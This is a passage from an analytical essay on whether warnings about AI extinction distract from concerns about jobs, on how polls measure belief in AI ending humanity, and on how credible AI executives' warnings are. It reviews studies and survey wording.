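The Covid-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four questions, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, about the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate"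 fell by more than half once the pandemic began.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

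The distinction also helps explain why other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh found fewer tweets about climate change when Covid-19 cases and deaths were higher, and took this as support for the finite pool of worry. But tweets show what people are talking about better than they show how worried people are about other issues.

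For AI, this suggests that stories about extinction could push job losses out of the news without making people less worried about losing their jobs. The lost coverage could still matter, because politicians may do less about a problem that nobody is discussing. Evensen and colleagues also suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people by 2020, which would make it hard to displace. If they are right, newer worries should be easier to displace, and for most people extinction from AI is a newer worry than unemployment.

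People badly affected by one crisis can also be more worried about other dangers. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 adults in Ukraine in the autumn of 2023. Among people who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about experiencing bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little impact. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and region. They think that people who have watched one system collapse may find it easier to imagine others collapsing. But they had no pre-war survey for comparison, and people who choose the most extreme answer to one question may tend to do so on others.

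In other studies that Błaszczyk and Dyczek review, concern about climate change fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose across several European countries. All of this research pairs climate change with a separate issue, whereas warnings about jobs and extinction are both about AI and so have more opportunity to reinforce each other.

### Nature's editorial and Price's reply

The most prominent version of the distraction hypothesis is Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial that the science journal published in June 2023. Its argument goes roughly like this:

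1. Talk of doomsday dominates debates about AI.
2. The image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop it, which encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating tech firms.
3. Talk of doomsday also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation, and leaves other communities out.
4. Attention and political effort are limited, so whatever goes to doomsday is lost to the harms AI already causes.
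5. People should therefore stop talking about doomsday and deal with the actual risks.

Talk of doomsday is more dominant in some settings than in others. Nature's editors were reporting the frustrations of AI researchers and ethicists. In the count of online news from 27 countries, existential risk came up much less often than economic harms. Extinction may have taken up much more of the discussion at government meetings.

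In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) went through a similar argument step by step and found little support for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction spread, but they think the success of ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for both. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he is not a neutral judge.

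The claim that talk of doomsday weakens regulation looks less convincing now than it did in 2023, because politicians in the United States and Britain responded to Jacob Coxon's warning by proposing restrictions on AI.

The complaint about who gets heard is harder to dismiss. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told Nature that open letters from industry leaders set limits on who counts as an expert. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many academics also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and that executives have long dominated policy debates in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. On this view, executives are prominent because they have money and power, whatever the topic.

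Swoboda and colleagues respond to the concern about limited political effort by pointing out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. These examples show that politicians were still paying attention to immediate harms, but not whether they would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about current systems but useless to someone worried about superintelligence.

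*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) replied to the editorial on different grounds, developing an argument from *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Price, a philosopher, asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Regulators will have to deal with both, and decisions about today's systems may limit what anyone can do about later ones. Brauner and Chan also wanted people to discuss both in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023).

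Price's main complaint is that Nature's editors ignored a basic rule of risk management. The worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In its simplest form, the rule is that a risk deserves attention if the probability of the disaster, *p*, times the loss, *L*, exceeds a threshold *T*. The lowest probability that deserves attention is then *T*/*L*, which falls as the loss grows.

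He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. A technology that could kill eight billion people should meet a much stricter standard. As a very crude upper limit, Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights. The AI Impacts median of 10% is a million times higher, although it concerns a whole technology and not a single flight.

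Price therefore argues that people who want to dismiss the extinction claim need to be far more certain than people who want to monitor it. One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. A critic who considers those probabilities guesswork is unlikely to be persuaded.

Even if Price is right, his rule shows only that ignoring a grave risk can be a serious mistake. Talk of extinction could still draw attention or resources away from other harms, and he accepts that time and money are finite. Someone could agree with him and still think that newspapers give extinction too much space.

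### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on whether readers are distracted comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The Zurich researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 in May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered the studies, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

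In each study, one group saw five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. Another group saw five about immediate risks, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For the "capability" question, they rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that this wording might mix up separate judgements, as the word "could" does in a headline. In Study 2 they asked instead how likely an outcome was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). Study 3 included all three questions. The table gives the effect of the existential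 headlines in points, with the adjusted P value in brackets.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
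| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but the effect was modest. In Study 3, it was about 6% of the range on the five-point scale and only about 3% on the ten-point scale, where it was not statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi report these effects only for capability, so it is less clear whether the headlines made a catastrophe seem more likely.

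Only one of the seven estimates for immediate risks, the 0.42 drop in their perceived impact in Study 2, points towards distraction. How seriously to take that drop depends partly on its adjusted P value. An ordinary P value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05, which means they accept a false alarm in one out of 20 tests when there is no real effect.

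Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, they should still expect about three and a half significant results at the 0.05 level (69 × 0.05). The chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.95^69, or about 97%. Adjusting the P values corrects for this because it requires stronger evidence from each test. For example, the rise of 0.36 in the perceived likelihood of immediate risks had an ordinary P value of 0.03, which might have been mistaken for proof of spillover, but its adjusted P value was 0.37.

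The drop of 0.42 held up much better after adjustment, with a P value of 0.051. That is just above the usual cut-off, but hardly weaker evidence than 0.049 would be. Study 3 gives a stronger reason for doubt, because more people answered the same question and the result was a rise of 0.11. Based on the unadjusted P value of 0.45, the plausible range for the effect in Study 3 is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of 0.42. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of risk, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of the statements. These differences might explain the conflicting results, or the drop might have been due to chance.

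Hoes and Gilardi summarize their results as showing no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than their paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which seems right. Study 3 was also large enough to suggest that any distraction from reading a few headlines is small.

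The evidence for spillover is weak but slightly better. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are positive, but only the one from Study 1 is significant after adjustment. Four of the others come from the same people answering different questions in Study 3, so they don't count as four separate confirmations.

In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. It is strange to rate the end of humanity as no more significant than biased decisions or false information, so some participants may not have had literal extinction in mind.

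The control group limits what the experiments can show about distraction. They compare reading about extinction with reading nothing, but critics complain that editors run stories about extinction instead of stories about immediate harms. A test of that complaint would compare the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms. If headlines about bias and job losses raise concern about those harms, replacing them with headlines about extinction would leave readers less concerned, even if the extinction headlines don't reduce that concern themselves.

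The article also groups job losses with bias, misinformation and other immediate risks, so a fall in concern about jobs could go unnoticed if concern about misinformation rose at the same time. It tests only whether warnings about extinction distract people from immediate risks, so it doesn't show whether headlines about lost jobs make people more or less afraid of extinction.

Participants saw the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas any crowding out in the news would happen over months. They were volunteers from a paid survey site, balanced for sex and ideology but not a random sample. They took part in the first half of 2024, two years before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's post. People who have since read a great deal about both risks might react differently, and the experiments on repetition suggest they would react less.

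### Both warnings in one message

No published experiment seems to have compared a single message about both jobs and extinction with each warning alone. Message tests have ranked warnings about jobs above warnings about extinction, but only as separate messages. No one seems to have published a replication of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still relies on their study as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals. It leaves open whether such talk affects funding, regulation or the choice of experts, which is closer to what worried Nature's editors.

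The closest experiments on mixed messages are about climate change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe one by Genschel and colleagues, who found that Europeans supported climate policies less when a message also mentioned Covid-19 or Russian military aggression than when it mentioned only climate change. By analogy, adding extinction to a warning about jobs might reduce support for retraining or unemployment benefits. But people in the experiment may have been just as concerned about climate change and thought that governments needed the money for hospitals or defence. In another experiment, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

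Hou and colleagues came closer to testing spillover by giving readers a packet of articles about catastrophe from AI. The packet worsened readers' opinion of AI in general, but the evidence favored no effect on their answers about job replacement. If a bad overall impression of AI automatically spread to every specific risk, those answers should have changed too. With a group of that size, though, the study could easily have missed a small spillover.

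There is even less evidence for discounting. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their studies, from feelings about AI to belief in conspiracies, but not how much people trusted the source of a headline. Some commentators do discount the warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a post on the website fast.ai, questions whether people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement meant it. It argues that if industry leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

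That argument works against somebody who expects extinction soon, but signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to that view. The argument is also about the gap between what executives say and do, which would exist even if they never mentioned jobs. Whether adding the extinction claim makes a warning about jobs less believable is a separate question.

Four versions of the radio interview would be enough to test all three predictions. The researcher could warn about jobs, extinction, both or neither, while the rest of the interview stayed the same. If the extinction warning distracts people from jobs, those who hear both warnings should worry less about jobs than those who hear only the jobs warning. If worrying about extinction makes people worry about jobs too, those who hear only the extinction warning should worry more about jobs than those who hear neither. If listeners discount mixed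 warnings, they should trust the researcher less when she gives both than when she warns only about jobs, especially if they already thought extinction absurd.

### Job fears and pessimism in the CBS News poll

People who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in general, according to a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults on 16–18 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's post. CBS News does not report how large the difference was or which "other aspects" of AI these people were more pessimistic about. Similarly, CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) found in March that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it.

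We would expect this if fear for jobs made people fear AI as a whole, but also if people who already distrusted AI readily believed that it would put others out of work.

A third possibility is that something else makes people pessimistic about both. Suppose 40% of the public distrusts big technology companies. Of these people, 90% expect job losses and 70% are gloomy about AI in other ways. Among everyone else, 50% expect job losses and 20% are gloomy. Within each group, people who expect job losses are just as likely to be gloomy as people who don't. Across the whole public, 47% of those who expect job losses would be gloomy, compared with 26% of those who don't. A pollster would find a gap of 21 points even though neither belief affected the other.

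In surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), expectations of job losses have risen since 2024 while general concern about AI has hardly changed. If fear for jobs were making people more concerned about AI in general, both should have risen. The trends are therefore rough evidence against a large effect, unless something else was reassuring people at the same time.

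## What polls about AI ending humanity measure

Between October 2025 and September 2026, four polls asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, and the headline figures ranged from 27% to 73%. The lowest comes from The Argument, an online magazine whose poll Jain describes, and the highest from the Quinnipiac University Poll. Most of that range comes from differences between the questions. Sampling error explains very little of it, because the margins of error are only a few points.

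The 53% that SmarterArticles cites comes from an online survey by Yahoo/YouGov (2025). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the Politico poll, which the research firm Public First also ran online. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the dates of Quinnipiac's interviews.

| Poll | Question, in paraphrase | Answers in the headline figure | Total | Sample | Dates |
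|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Will humanity go extinct because of AI? | Likely | 27% | 3,008 registered voters | 29 May – 3 June 2026 |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Very or somewhat likely | 53% | 1,770 adults | 23–27 October 2025 |
| Politico/Public First | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | Almost certain (17%), significant (20%), moderate (26%) | 63% | 2,064 adults | 13–15 September 2026 |
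| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned | 73% | 1,202 adults | 24–27 September 2026 |

None of the pollsters simply asked people whether AI will end humanity, though headlines can give that impression. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports on the Yahoo News survey, in which the 53% includes people who thought this was only "somewhat likely".

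### Where pollsters draw the line

Each headline figure depends on which answers the pollster includes. Politico's figure would have been 37% if it had counted only people who called the risk "significant" or "almost certain". Quinnipiac's would have been 38% instead of 73% if it had counted only those who were "very concerned".

The other 26 points in Politico's figure came from people who answered "moderate". The Blaze reports that this was the most popular answer among both Trump voters (27%) and Harris voters (29%). A middle answer suits people who have never thought about the question, because it avoids both alarm and dismissal. The word "moderate" also has no fixed meaning. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 3% might call the risk moderate because the chance is small but the loss would be total, while someone else might choose the same answer because they think the chance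 is 40%.

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports Politico's summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The share who think it *could* happen is probably higher, because people who see a low risk also think it could happen, and only 10% told YouGov in April 2023 that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. The headline's word "fear" is harder to justify, since somebody can see a moderate risk without being afraid of it.

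### Concern, probability and severity

Poll questions about concern don't separate how likely people think an event is from how bad they think it would be. In the simplest model, a person's concern is the probability she gives an event multiplied by the loss she thinks it would cause. A 1% chance of a disaster then worries her as much as a 50% chance of something one-fiftieth as bad, and a pollster can't tell from her answer which of the two she has in mind.

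Some people may also answer "very concerned" to express how terrible the end of the human race would be, since "not at all concerned" can sound as if they wouldn't mind it. Critics of such questions expect this to raise the reported level of concern.

A YouGov poll of 7–11 April 2023 provides a check. The same 1,000 Americans rated both their concern about nine possible causes of human extinction and how likely each one was. YouGov did not ask people about their concern if they had already called a cause impossible. These are the percentages who gave at least a "somewhat" answer for six of the nine:

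| Cause of extinction | Concerned | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 | 70 |
| World war | 66 | 67 |
| AI | 46 | 44 |
| An act of God | 42 | 62 |
| Global inability to have children | 31 | 36 |
| Alien invasion | 25 | 25 |

For AI, the two questions gave almost the same result, so there is little sign that asking about concern inflated the figure, though the 46% and the 44% may not be the same people. The two measures differ much more for an act of God. Many people think God may well end the human race but aren't worried about it, perhaps because they expect to be saved.

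The rest of Quinnipiac's wording is a more likely reason for its high figure. People only had to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and humanity might well survive a threat. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked a stricter question about whether people were concerned that a technology *will cause* the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned while 45% were not. That 41% should include anyone worried that AI will end the human race, since AI is a technology.

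Part of this 32-point gap may come from the difference between phone and online polling. Birnbaum reports that Quinnipiac conducted its March AI poll by phone. Quinnipiac's September release says that some people "volunteer" an answer that wasn't on offer, which suggests that interviewers asked the questions in that poll too. On the phone, people have to tell a stranger that they have no opinion, and Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* reports that only 2% did so on human survival. In YouGov's online survey, 14% took neither side. If they had split evenly, YouGov's figure would have been 48%, still leaving a gap of 25 points to attribute to the wording and the news.

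The 73% may also reflect general unease about AI. In March, 80% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). That is only seven points higher than the share concerned about human survival in September. Quinnipiac also asked in September which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents, so many of the 73% may have been thinking of wars or engineered diseases rather than loss of control.

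### What happens, and by when

The Argument and Yahoo News both asked about likelihood but got 27% and 53%. Part of the reason may be that they asked about different outcomes. A collapse that left millions of people alive could count as AI "destroying humanity", but not as extinction. Yahoo News also asked its question late in the survey, after many others about AI, including whether chatbots make people dumber and whether users worry about addiction.

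The Argument surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, but this probably made little difference. Demand Progress (2025), an American campaign group, published results for both groups on a question about dangerous uses of AI, and 66% of registered voters and 63% of all adults answered "yes". Registered voters were slightly more likely to say "yes", so this difference doesn't explain why The Argument's figure was lower.

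None of the four questions has a deadline. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% within a thousand. Anyone who expected AI to end humanity within ten years should be among that 18%, so at least 26 of the 44 percentage points for AI must come from people who were thinking further ahead, were unsure about the next decade or contradicted themselves.

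A likelihood question with no deadline can also sort people strangely. In The Argument's poll, someone who expects machines to replace humanity in 300 years would count as expecting extinction. Evan Hubinger, who estimates a chance of more than 10% within a decade, would be grouped with the 73% of voters who did not expect it, unless he would call that chance "likely".

### Leading questions and agreement bias

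Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to a question or agree with a statement regardless of its content. People may do it to be polite, or because agreeing takes less thought than looking for objections. To measure it, pollsters can ask half of a sample whether they agree that AI is likely to end humanity, and the other half whether they agree that it is unlikely to. If 60% agree with each statement, at least 20% would probably agree with both.

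Demand Progress asked whether people believed that AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave examples such as developing biological weapons and blackmailing users. Among all adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question is especially easy to say yes to, because a person could do so on the basis of blackmail alone, and the examples suggested dangers to people who hadn't thought of any.

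The four polls in the table are less open to this problem, since "how likely" and "how concerned" questions can't be answered with yes. But such questions still suggest that the danger is worth asking about. YouGov tried to find out how much that matters. In its poll of 3 April 2023, the extinction question followed one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints that this was leading, YouGov dropped the first question from its next poll and asked the second after the extinction question. It also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible and asked about eight other causes. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

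This is good evidence that the earlier questions had not produced the 46% on their own. But YouGov changed several things at once, and some of the effects may have cancelled out. For example, removing the mention of profound risks could have lowered concern, while listing nine ways for humanity to end could have raised it.

YouGov also tested the wording of a question about pausing some AI development for six months. One random third of the sample saw a plain question, another saw one that cited technology leaders' worries, and the rest saw one that cited both the leaders and their critics. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. With about 330 people in each group, though, a five-point effect could easily have gone undetected. Small changes of emphasis probably matter less than changes in what people are judging, as when they rate the chance of extinction in one poll and their worry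 about a threat in another.

### News during the interviews

The two highest figures come from September 2026. Politico's poll began five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and one day after the company's chief executive called for slower AI development. Quinnipiac began interviewing on 24 September, and its press release opens by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a third poll from that month.

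The news probably raised the September figures, but it can't explain the whole range. The Argument polled seven months after Yahoo News and got a figure half as high, although no other poll suggests that fear of AI collapsed in between. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% said more harm, compared with 55% in March, so weeks of alarming news had not changed that opinion. People could still have become more worried about human survival. To find out, Quinnipiac would have to repeat its September question when AI is out of the headlines.

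### The alien test

In April 2023, a quarter of Americans said that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. This suggests that people readily call a catastrophe "somewhat likely" when a pollster asks them to rate it, and that the 44% figure for AI is weaker evidence of belief in the risk than it seems.

The comparison gives some idea of how many people agree to such questions easily, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that 19% really believe in extinction by AI. Some people do expect aliens, and others may agree more readily with a threat that has been in the news than with one from films. Another sign of easy agreement is that one person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including aliens, asteroids and a worldwide failure to have children.

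People answer differently when they have to choose among possible causes of human extinction. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 Americans in August to pick up to three of the most likely causes. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26%, a meteor or asteroid 22%, robots or AI 16%, a zombie apocalypse 3%, and an alien invasion 2%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults in April 2023 to pick only the most likely cause. AI got 4% and nuclear war 42%.

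When people can choose only three causes, the share who name aliens falls from 25% to 2%, while the share who name AI falls from 44% to 16%. This suggests that the answers about AI reflect more than a habit of agreeing. But we can't treat 16% as the true share of believers, because someone who thinks AI is likely to end humanity will leave it out if they consider three other causes more likely.

Limiting people to three choices can also mislead us about who is worried. In YouGov's August poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. This doesn't mean Republicans were more afraid of it, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

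### Likely extinction, low priority

Thinking that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have little effect on whether people consider it a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Because the percentages are rounded, the real difference could be somewhat larger or zero.

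People can worry about AI without ranking it among their top two problems. A voter who can't afford her rent or medicine may put those first. Still, the end of humanity would seem to outrank almost anything, yet something else came first for most of the people who said it was likely.

SmarterArticles offers two further signs of low salience. Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries covered 16 subjects but not AI, and only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest AI safety protest yet. Neither is very strong evidence about belief, because respondents couldn't choose a worry that wasn't on the list and few people march about any issue.

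When pollsters suggest a policy, support is much higher. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and Politico found 48% in favour of a pause. Very few people told CBS News that AI should stop completely. But agreeing to a policy in a survey commits people to no more than agreeing with a forecast does. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, similarly pointed out that the same voters' support for a universal basic income if AI causes widespread problems depends on whether they imagine $15,000 each or $50,000.

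### How people arrive at an answer

One explanation of the gap is that many people have no settled opinion about AI and extinction until a pollster asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this kind of explanation in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He studied Americans who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed sides from one interview to the next on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

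Converse found that people's answers to the same question matched about equally well whether they were given two or four years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well, because opinions that really change tend to drift further apart with time. He concluded that a minority held a stable view and the rest answered almost at random, giving what he later called "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern among people with real opinions. His objection applies fairly well to questions about AI destroying humanity.

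In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people hold a mixture of often conflicting ideas about most subjects. They pick these up from the news and from conversation, and reject some that clash with their values. When an interviewer asks a question, they answer from whichever ideas come to mind first. Their answer is genuine, but they could give a different one the next week.

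For example, suppose a man has heard ten things about AI, four alarming and six reassuring, and answers a poll according to whichever one comes to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, the chance of an alarmed answer is 40%. If the question mentions extinction, or he heard about Coxon that morning, each alarming idea might become twice as likely to come to mind as each reassuring one. The chance of an alarmed answer is then 8 in 14, or 57%, even though he knows nothing new about AI.

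One finding from YouGov's April 2023 survey fits Zaller's account well. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be worried about the human race ending, so many people must have become worried, or realised they were, when they heard a cause. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

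Other results suggest that people don't answer questions about AI at random. Among those who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. Random answers would not produce the difference in concern about AI, though age may explain some of it, since frequent users tend to be younger.

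The matching 46% results in YouGov's two April polls don't show that people's opinions were stable, because the polls questioned different people. Even in a single group, the total would stay the same if half the believers became doubters and an equal number of doubters became believers. To detect such changes, pollsters would have to interview the same people more than once, and Converse had data from interviews of this kind. Nobody seems to have published such a study of the general public's belief in extinction by AI.

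### Distance, helplessness and party politics

People may also really believe AI could cause extinction but see no reason to act on it now. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but support one in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most contact with AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly the decision would hurt Republicans.

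If a poll question about AI ending humanity has no deadline, a voter who expects extinction in the 23rd century can answer yes and still consistently vote based on food prices.

Helplessness is another possible explanation. Someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity and that nothing can stop it has little reason to make it a voting issue. Support for a pause suggests that many people think governments could do something, though they may still doubt that their own vote would make a difference. Pollsters could test this by asking people who expect extinction whether anyone can prevent it. If helplessness explains the gap, those who say no should be the least likely to put AI among their top issues.

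Voters may also have had no way to act on their belief, because neither party offered them a clear choice. The Washington Times (2026) reports that voters in an NBC News poll from February and March trusted neither party to handle AI. When people name their top issues, they may think mainly of what politicians are already arguing about. Since The Argument's poll, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and President Trump has dismissed the danger. If voters left AI off their lists of top issues because they lacked a choice, more of them should name it as candidates take opposing sides.

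These explanations don't exclude each other. A person can have a vague opinion about a distant event that she also feels powerless to prevent.

### A better question

A better question would name the outcome, set a deadline and ask for a number. One example is "What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that AI will cause the death of every human before 2050?" People should also be able to answer that they don't know. Permanent disempowerment and mass unemployment would each need a separate question.

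Pollsters should also specify what laws and safety measures people should assume. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), for example, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". To get an overall estimate as well, pollsters could ask for one probability if governments do nothing more, another if they impose strict rules, and the probability that they will impose such rules.

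Many people say 50% when they have no idea, so interviewers should ask anyone who gives that answer whether they mean even odds. Whole percentages are too coarse for someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, but that person could choose from a list that runs from "less than one in a million" to "more likely than not".

To measure how readily people agree with this kind of question, a pollster could ask a random part of the sample the same question about an alien invasion. The pollster should ask separately how concerned people are and how bad the outcome would be. The poll should start with an open-ended question about the country's most important problems, before any mention of AI.

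The most useful addition would be to interview the same people again a month or two later and ask what they had heard in between. If many of them moved between 5% and 60% without learning anything new, even a precisely worded question would not measure a settled belief.

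## Who gives the warning, and whether people trust them

Hardly anyone who answers a poll about AI can check whether it could cause human extinction, so respondents have to decide whom to believe. Most of the people they hear from are strangers with something to gain or lose. Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for how believable a speaker is.

### Competence and honesty

The psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley split credibility into two judgements in *Communication and Persuasion* (1953): whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and whether he is willing to tell it. A listener needs both, because a knowledgeable speaker can lie and an honest one can be mistaken.

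The heads of AI companies do fairly well on competence. They see unreleased models and the results of internal tests, though knowing how to build an AI system doesn't make anyone good at predicting what it will do to humanity. Their honesty is harder to judge, because they sell the product they are warning about.

Selling AI can make people more convincing when they warn about it. People expect a seller to call his product safe, so they have less reason to suspect him when he calls it dangerous. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested this idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), using arguments from a convicted criminal. He persuaded few people that prosecutors should have less power, but when he argued that they should have more, he was about as persuasive as a prosecutor. A chief executive who says his own technology might kill everyone seems to be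 in the same position as the criminal arguing for stronger prosecutors, provided the warning really goes against his interests.

Distrust of a speaker may also fade faster than memory of his claim. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as atomic submarines. Some students believed that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others believed that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students no longer connected the claim with its source. Later researchers found this delayed effect only under some conditions. Still, it would fit Pillai and Fazio's finding that participants kept poor track of who had shared a headline.

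### "Doom is marketing"

Some critics think warnings from AI companies are a sales pitch. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The leaders of AI companies say that their technology could end humanity.
2. A technology that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful.
3. Investors, customers and governments will pay more for powerful technology, so the warning benefits the companies.
4. The leaders give the warning because of that benefit and not because they believe it.
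5. Their warnings are therefore no evidence that AI could end humanity.

In another version, the motive is regulation rather than sales, and the leaders want the public frightened enough to demand rules that large companies can afford but small rivals can't.

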